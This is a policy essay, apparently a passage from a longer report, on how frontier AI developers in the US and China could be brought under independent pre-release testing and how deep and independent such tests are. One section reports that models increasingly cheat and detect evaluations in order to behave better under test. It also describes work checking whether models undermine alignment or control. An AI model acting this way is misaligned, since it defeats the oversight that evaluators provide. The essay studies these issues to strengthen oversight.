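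China's regime has a pass mark and a regulator that can keep a product off the market, but it mostly tests for the wrong thing. Chinese regulators remain focused on whether content follows state rules rather than on catastrophic misuse, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A model could pass by refusing to discuss politics even if it can hack into a power company's systems. Developers can also do the assessment themselves. The rules exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, including those a company uses only internally.

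The regulator may be widening its focus. In September 2026 it warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. If the regulator added dangerous capabilities to its compulsory assessment, China could have a pre-release test for them sooner than the United States.

For now, Chinese testing of such capabilities is voluntary or needs no consent:

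- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tested Z.ai's GLM-4.6, invites companies to register their models, tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026)). According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a major state-backed testing institution has widened its benchmark to cover frontier risks. A holdout can simply not register.
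- Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed, assesses frontier risks in a series of reports, most recently Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It develops models of its own, so it is not a disinterested judge of its competitors.
- Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). In August 2026 it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold.

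Chinese developers have also made public commitments, with poor results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic pledges in 2025, and that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. Its reviewers described leaving catastrophic risk entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". That is harsh, since the Chinese government does regulate these companies, but its guidance has so far not addressed catastrophic risk.

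No Chinese developer has publicly announced an agreement to let foreign testers examine its unreleased models, as American developers have with CAISI. Z.ai has mentioned outside tests for cyberattack and scheming but not who ran them, so a private arrangement is possible. China's own AI safety body is not an obvious partner. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not seem set up to test models.

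Admitting a foreign tester may also become legally dangerous. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese officials meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense. If they did so, a company would need Beijing's permission to give unreleased weights to a foreign government. That would matter most for ByteDance, because foreigners cannot download and test its closed Doubao models as they do GLM-5.3.

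The United States could in principle offer Chinese developers more computing power if they accept testing, by licensing more chips or more time on chips in foreign data centers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. A July article in Lawfare describes meetings with AI researchers in China, almost all of whom complained of a shortage. Rented chips would suit this better, because the supplier can cut off a developer that stops cooperating. But export controls exist to keep American companies ahead, and few politicians would relax them in exchange for testing. Asia Society also heard the argument that the shortage leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests.

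### Developers that give their weights away

Once an open-weight model is released, outsiders can test it without the developer's consent. They need that consent only before release, when a bad result can still stop attackers from getting the model. Open-weight developers have some revenue at stake, even though refusing to buy seems a weak threat against a company that charges nothing for the download.

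Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Once the weights were public, other companies could host the model and sell access to it. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot wants a share of what these companies earn, and that Alibaba has followed its example. Webster also notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, so most businesses will rent the models from a host.

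Cloud companies that host other developers' models, as Microsoft has done with DeepSeek's R1, could ask for an independent test. A host could list a model on launch day only if the developer had given an evaluator the weights several weeks earlier, and make other developers wait. A company that depends on hosts to meet demand would then lose some of its best weeks of sales by refusing. This would do more good than waiting for someone to test the published weights, which would give developers little reason to change what they do.

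If only one host did this, it would lose customers to its competitors, so all the large hosts would need to adopt the same rule. CNAS has proposed something similar, asking the Commerce Department to set security-testing practices for cloud providers that run models from untrusted developers. The tests would have to cover the hosted product as well as the weights, because a host can add or omit filters. Hall (2026) points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that open weights show the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls.

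Hosts could not test every model. Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a result for the original is weak evidence about a version that somebody has retrained to stop refusing requests. A criminal group with enough hardware can also avoid hosts. But a hosting condition could give the developer a reason to allow a test before it publishes the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. For Chinese models, the Chinese government is best placed to enforce such a rule. Cheung and Wang say the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop a release but has chosen not to. Open models win users and goodwill abroad for Chinese technology, and because the strongest American models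 are some months ahead, Chinese officials can expect new dangers to appear in those models first.

Beijing has begun to consider limits on releasing AI models. The Commerce Ministry discussed simple licenses for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The strictest option was to bar public release of the most advanced models (CNAS, 2026). At a roundtable held by China's supreme court, the law professor Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology, frontier technology would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. By late October China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI called "not the end of open weight". Chen's middle tier would amount to testing before release, though presumably by a Chinese tester.

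Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, which suggests that a short delay is commercially bearable. CAISI's evaluation of the previous model took only about a week longer than that.

### Developers that sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the American company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it still had no product on sale in late 2025. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and Reuters reported that its investors included Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia.

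If a developer sells no product, a rating agency has nothing to grade and no customers to inform, and a government can't apply pressure by refusing to buy. The public has little to react to unless something leaks or goes wrong. The same is true of the strongest internal models at OpenAI or Google, even though both companies have plenty of customers. Customers who see a good result for the product on sale learn nothing about its unreleased successor.

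Most legal duties also fail to reach these developers. Senator Warner's bill would give testers access 45 days before release, so a company that never released a model would never have to provide it. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois depend on revenue, which Safe Superintelligence lacked. Anthropic's proposed threshold of $1 billion in research spending would work better, since Safe Superintelligence would cross it by spending a third of its known funds in one year.

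Rules tied to release also create a bad incentive to keep models internal for longer, if launching a model means weeks of testing and the risk of a government block while using it internally means neither. The developer may lose some sales, but a model that speeds up its own research is still valuable to it.

California requires large developers to send the state a summary, by default every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But developers write these summaries themselves, and the law does not require an outsider to check them.

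### Computing power, money and staff

A legal duty can take effect when a developer trains a model instead of when it releases one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report to the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results, whether or not they sold anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

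Such a large training run is hard to hide from whoever supplies the chips. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Renting 100,000 chips for 29 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $140 million. Newer chips would do the same work in less time, but the bill would still be among the largest a cloud company issues. A law could require cloud companies to report any customer that used this much computing, and to suspend service if the customer refused a test.

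A cloud supplier would see how many chips a customer used but not necessarily whether the customer was training a model or running one. A customer could also divide the work among several suppliers, so all of them would have to report to the same agency. Supplier reports would not cover Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centers. For companies that own their hardware, the government would need records of chip purchases and the right to inspect. Methods also improve, so a dangerous model may eventually need less computing power than any threshold set today.

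Suppliers are unlikely to impose a test on their own initiative. They would risk losing a very large order, and some have conflicts of interest. Alphabet was reportedly an investor in Safe Superintelligence, had agreed to supply it with chips and also competed with it. A developer in that position would be right to refuse Alphabet's staff as testers, but the conflict of interest would not justify refusing an evaluator with no stake in either company.

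Investors have more direct power over a company with no revenue, because it cannot continue without them. They could make each payment depend on an outside evaluation, much as lenders ask for audited accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that investors also help pay for public assessments of auditor quality. But investors have the most power just before they pay, and a sought-after founder can choose whichever investor demands the least. Like insurers, they would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, so they have little reason to pay for deep tests. An established company like Google can fund its internal models from profits without raising money from investors.

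Staff are often the only people who know that an untested internal model exists. California's law bars developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it covers only those who work on the most serious safety risks. It applies to any company that trains a large enough model, whatever its revenue, so it could protect these employees at a developer with no customers. In a small company, though, managers could easily guess who had made a report. In China, the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. Even if a whistleblower tells a regulator where to look, the regulator still needs the power to demand a test.

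Rival developers might agree to test one another. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly did so in 2026, but the plan covered only their public models.

### Agreements between governments

Governments could each test the companies in their own territory and exchange the results, without admitting foreign testers. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for alerting each other to incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes (*U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

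An incident channel is much easier to agree on than testing, because each side reports only what has already gone wrong. Testing requires someone who can speak for the evaluators. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that in both countries the people with authority are often not the ones who know how to evaluate models. In the United States, no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. Neither government would readily tell the other about its companies' secret models, so internal models would probably be the last to be covered.

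Experts connected with China's World Internet Conference have proposed shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, with protocols for halting a model's deployment (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Car testers already share work. Euro NCAP's September results included a rating for the Kia K4 based mainly on ANCAP's crash tests in Australia, with some additional testing in Europe. Euro NCAP has also held meetings for Chinese manufacturers with help from two Chinese laboratories. American and Chinese evaluators could begin by running the same tests on a model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.3, and comparing scores. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and each would learn how far it could rely on the other's results.

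## Submitting in form and submitting in substance

Even if every developer admitted a tester, the tests might reveal little. Comprehensive coverage requires both breadth, meaning how many frontier developers have independent testers, and quality in each test. A test's quality depends on how deep and how early it is, and on how free the tester is from the developer's influence. Strength in one of these aspects doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a deep test that ends after the decision it should inform may do no more good than a shallow one.

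Breadth is easier to count than depth, so a developer under pressure has a reason to appear independently evaluated while doing as little as possible. For example, the companies that signed the White House accord can meet their December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not started work.

### The passenger's side

When IIHS introduced its small overlap test in 2012, it crashed cars only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many carry no passenger. It encouraged makers to strengthen that side first if this let them improve more models quickly. Four years later, IIHS ran the same 40 mph test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings.

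| SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Seven vehicles are a small sample, and IIHS thought that normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V, but it can hardly explain the 13-inch difference in the RAV4.

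With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and Rogue looked different on the driver's and passenger's sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the barrier still pushed much farther into them on the passenger's side, so an inspector who only looked at the structure would have missed the problem.

IIHS also repeated its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of a RAV4 and a CR-V, and both did well. Makers had a reason to strengthen both sides for that test, because many models sell worldwide and testers in countries that drive on the left already ran it on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides for it. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in that test in 2017 and made the rating a condition of its highest award the next year.

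AI developers could also prepare for a known test and neglect everything else. Having several evaluators choose their own tests would make this harder, just as the foreign crash testers made it harder for carmakers to prepare only for the moderate overlap test.

### Short visits and narrow questions

AI evaluators seem to be getting less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in the summer of 2026 that some testers had only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they once had. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and reach its usage limit before finishing a large evaluation.

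Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the example period in the EU's Code of Practice. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR called the assessment preliminary and disclosed these terms, so careful readers could allow for them. But a simple list of models that outsiders had tested before release would include Mythos 5.1 alongside models they had studied far more thoroughly.

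Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that starting evaluations just before launch is too late, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm while its developer is training or testing it. Evaluators have therefore asked to work inside the companies for weeks or months, an arrangement called embedding. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

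On 16 November OpenAI named four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that develops tools for examining AI) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, including during training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

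This is far more than the six days that METR and Redwood Research had after the break-in, but the assessors still see less than employees do. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

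In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman did.

A narrow scope can also undermine a compulsory audit. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that the law covered too little to change employers' behavior much.

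### Findings without the evidence

METR's longest assessment at Anthropic was much deeper than its work on Mythos 5.1. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

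Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because faster development is what worries METR.

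METR had also secured the right to report that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It freely published its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

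Anthropic therefore did not hide a bad result, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. A second evaluator with the same access could check that judgment. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full, unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

OpenAI also wants some control over when assessors release their findings. In September 2026 it published seven principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor discloses them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but without a firm deadline, a developer could prolong the fix and delay the report until people lost interest in it.

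### Tests that models have seen or can recognize

A developer can also spoil a test by training its model on the questions, whether on purpose or because they happened to be in the training data. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. The benchmark may also be too easy, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

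A developer that wants to seem safe can make its safeguards look stronger than they are by training its model on the prompts that testers use to check refusals. It gains little by inflating the model's hacking score.

Evaluators can respond by writing new tests and keeping them private, but this is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious flaws that nobody had published. EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a private test as large as ExploitBench, which has 41, would cost about $2 million to $4 million.

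A model may also detect a test and behave better than usual. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this because they were programmed to, but an AI model can learn to do it without anyone intending it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect when they are being evaluated. Testers then have to work out how a model that detects a test would behave outside it.

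Deeper access helps evaluators detect whether a model behaves differently when tested. An evaluator inside the company can compare the model's behavior in tests with records of its ordinary work, and can check its written reasoning for signs that it is treating a task as a possible test. Apollo Research plans to study how models behave in internal use and whether evaluators could detect reasoning about undermining alignment or control. An evaluator that can only send prompts has to make its tests realistic enough that the model can't distinguish them from ordinary use, which gets harder as models improve.

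### Assurance levels and minimum terms

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for the properties of a particular system.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the whole company.
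- At AAL-3, auditors accept still fewer assumptions and examine the company's systems and processes more fully.
- At AAL-4, auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to run early trials of both.

In January 2026 they put the best current practice at AAL-1. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 fits that level, as do UK AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, which measured one ability of one model. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic come closer to AAL-2, because METR saw internal data and a private version of the company's risk report. But that work was about the speed of AI research, and an AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's other risks. These placements are rough, since no official body assigns the levels. Illinois's compulsory audits could end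 up at any level.

A high level of access is worth less if the evaluator has a reason to please the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has published minimum terms called AEF-1 to protect evaluators' independence. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

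Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these terms make captured evaluators look independent. AEF-1's checklist covers staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not someone who left the company last month or is considering a job there. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR's assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR disclosed the talks, but an evaluator in that position should probably not have worked on the assessment.

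AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI even though Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

The forum's own open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), is stricter. The letter, which has more than 100 signatories, asks that no frontier company own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. It also asks that evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees and be protected from retaliation over unflattering findings. OpenAI's pilot uses several evaluators, as the letter requests, but does not give them the requested access. OpenAI's *Our first phase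 of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may cover some of what AEF-1's checklist leaves out.

The forum could fix the checklist by adding questions about past jobs and pending offers. An evaluator's hope of being invited back would be harder to deal with. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios, because the companies give access voluntarily. Even an unpaid evaluator needs that access, so refusing payment solves only part of the problem.

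### Whether companies act on what testers find

A good test does little to reduce danger if the developer ignores the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, is the most systematic study of how companies respond. It covers 449 reports that government AI institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

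The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Casper and colleagues judged that 211 of them were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a safety hazard by developers' own published standards. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

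The 86% of warnings counted as having no response may include some that developers fixed quietly or without crediting the tester, so companies did not necessarily ignore them all. But outsiders have no good way to tell a quiet fix from inaction. Governments did not make up for the lack of company responses. Casper and colleagues documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

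An AI evaluator may not get to test the developer's next model, so requiring the developer to reply to findings would help show what it had changed. American law requires the Department of Transportation to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board in writing within 90 days, though the department can decline to follow it. Drawing on industries such as transportation, Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following up on them. An AI developer could answer a finding in a page or two, and the evaluator could publish the reply next to its report.

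### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its staff to speak frankly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

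The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company needs some rules about secrets even when its staff talk to an approved evaluator. OpenAI also didn't cut METR off, and named it as an embedded assessor five weeks later. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed may avoid the evaluators, and the list of pre-approved contacts in Apollo Research's agreement probably adds to that caution.

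The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it doesn't ask for the same protection for employees who talk to them. A written rule letting staff answer an approved evaluator's questions, with a short list of exceptions, would protect employees and the company's real secrets.

### Doubts about the evaluators

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also point to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.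 An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

These criticisms suggest opposite biases. An evaluator with friends at a company might go easy on it, while one who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe might exaggerate what it finds. METR's recent record doesn't show a consistent bias either way. It published embarrassing findings about OpenAI's agents, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low. Still, a spouse's position or a recent job is a legitimate concern, and an evaluator can disclose it or assign someone else. Donors matter too, and Bak-Coleman complains that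 AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bringing in testers from outside the AI safety community would help. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defense contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Accounting and security firms have decades of experience checking companies' controls, but fewer of them know how to elicit a model's most dangerous abilities. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls might later assess them. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

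### Accrediting, assigning and paying evaluators

Accreditation would let buyers and regulators recognize a competent evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

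An accredited evaluator may still go easy on a developer that can hire someone else next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would both accredit auditors and assign them to developers. This would counter developers' influence better than disclosure, because a lenient auditor would gain no extra business. However, paying the fees would be voluntary, so a reluctant developer could stay out unless a law or a large buyer required an audit from the clearinghouse.

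Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No evaluator would then depend on a single company's payments. But the forum belongs to the industry, and its members could all decide to spend less after a run of bad results. A levy fixed as a share of revenue would be harder to cut.

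Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. That regulator has real power because nearly all brokers who deal with the public must belong to it and a government agency supervises it. An AI version without those two features would be another voluntary arrangement run by the companies it tests.

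*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* raises a more basic objection, that testing puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. It argues that evaluators assume from the start that companies may continue until someone else shows that a model is dangerous. It also quotes UK AISI as saying that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. This is a fair warning about developers that treat an outside test as a seal of approval. But governments decide where the burden falls. A law could forbid a release until the developer had shown its model was safe, and officials would still need independent evaluators to check the developer's evidence.

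### Whether wider coverage means weaker tests

If the number of evaluators stays the same, testing more developers leaves less time for each. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Suppose all 12 developers in the earlier table of outside testing had an assessment of that size twice a year for each of the four dangers in the EU's Code. Those 96 assessments would take about 2,600 person-weeks, or the full-time work of 57 people, assuming 46 working weeks a year. With only 20 qualified people, each assessment would get about a third of the time that METR had.

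Finding and training 57 specialists would be harder than paying them, especially because developers compete for the same people. At an assumed $500,000 per person, they would cost less than $30 million a year, about 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. This estimate excludes computing costs and the months of work needed to design a test like Zero Energy.

However, adding developers need not weaken standard capability tests, because evaluators can reuse a range like Zero Energy with little extra effort, and wider use spreads the work of designing it over more evaluations. The trade-off is much sharper for interviews and reviews of internal records, because evaluators have to start again at each company.

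Wider coverage could also lower quality by weakening the terms of evaluation. A law or pledge meant to bring in a reluctant developer may require only what every company will accept, and a developer that had offered more could then cut back to that minimum. A rule that sets a minimum should at least require developers to disclose the access they actually give, so that any cutback is visible. On the other hand, an evaluator with a right to test 12 developers would depend less on any one developer's goodwill than an evaluator that works with three.

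Evaluators have too few people to do everything, so they have to choose. France's AI evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI summarizes, recommends starting with the decision a result could affect. Evaluators could run the standard tests on every developer's best models and send embedded teams only to the few companies whose models score highest or that already use much stronger models internally. A developer just behind the leaders would get an embedded team once its model reached a set threshold, such as completing a range that only the leading models had solved. The threshold would have to cover internal models too, or a company could postpone the embedded team by delaying a release.
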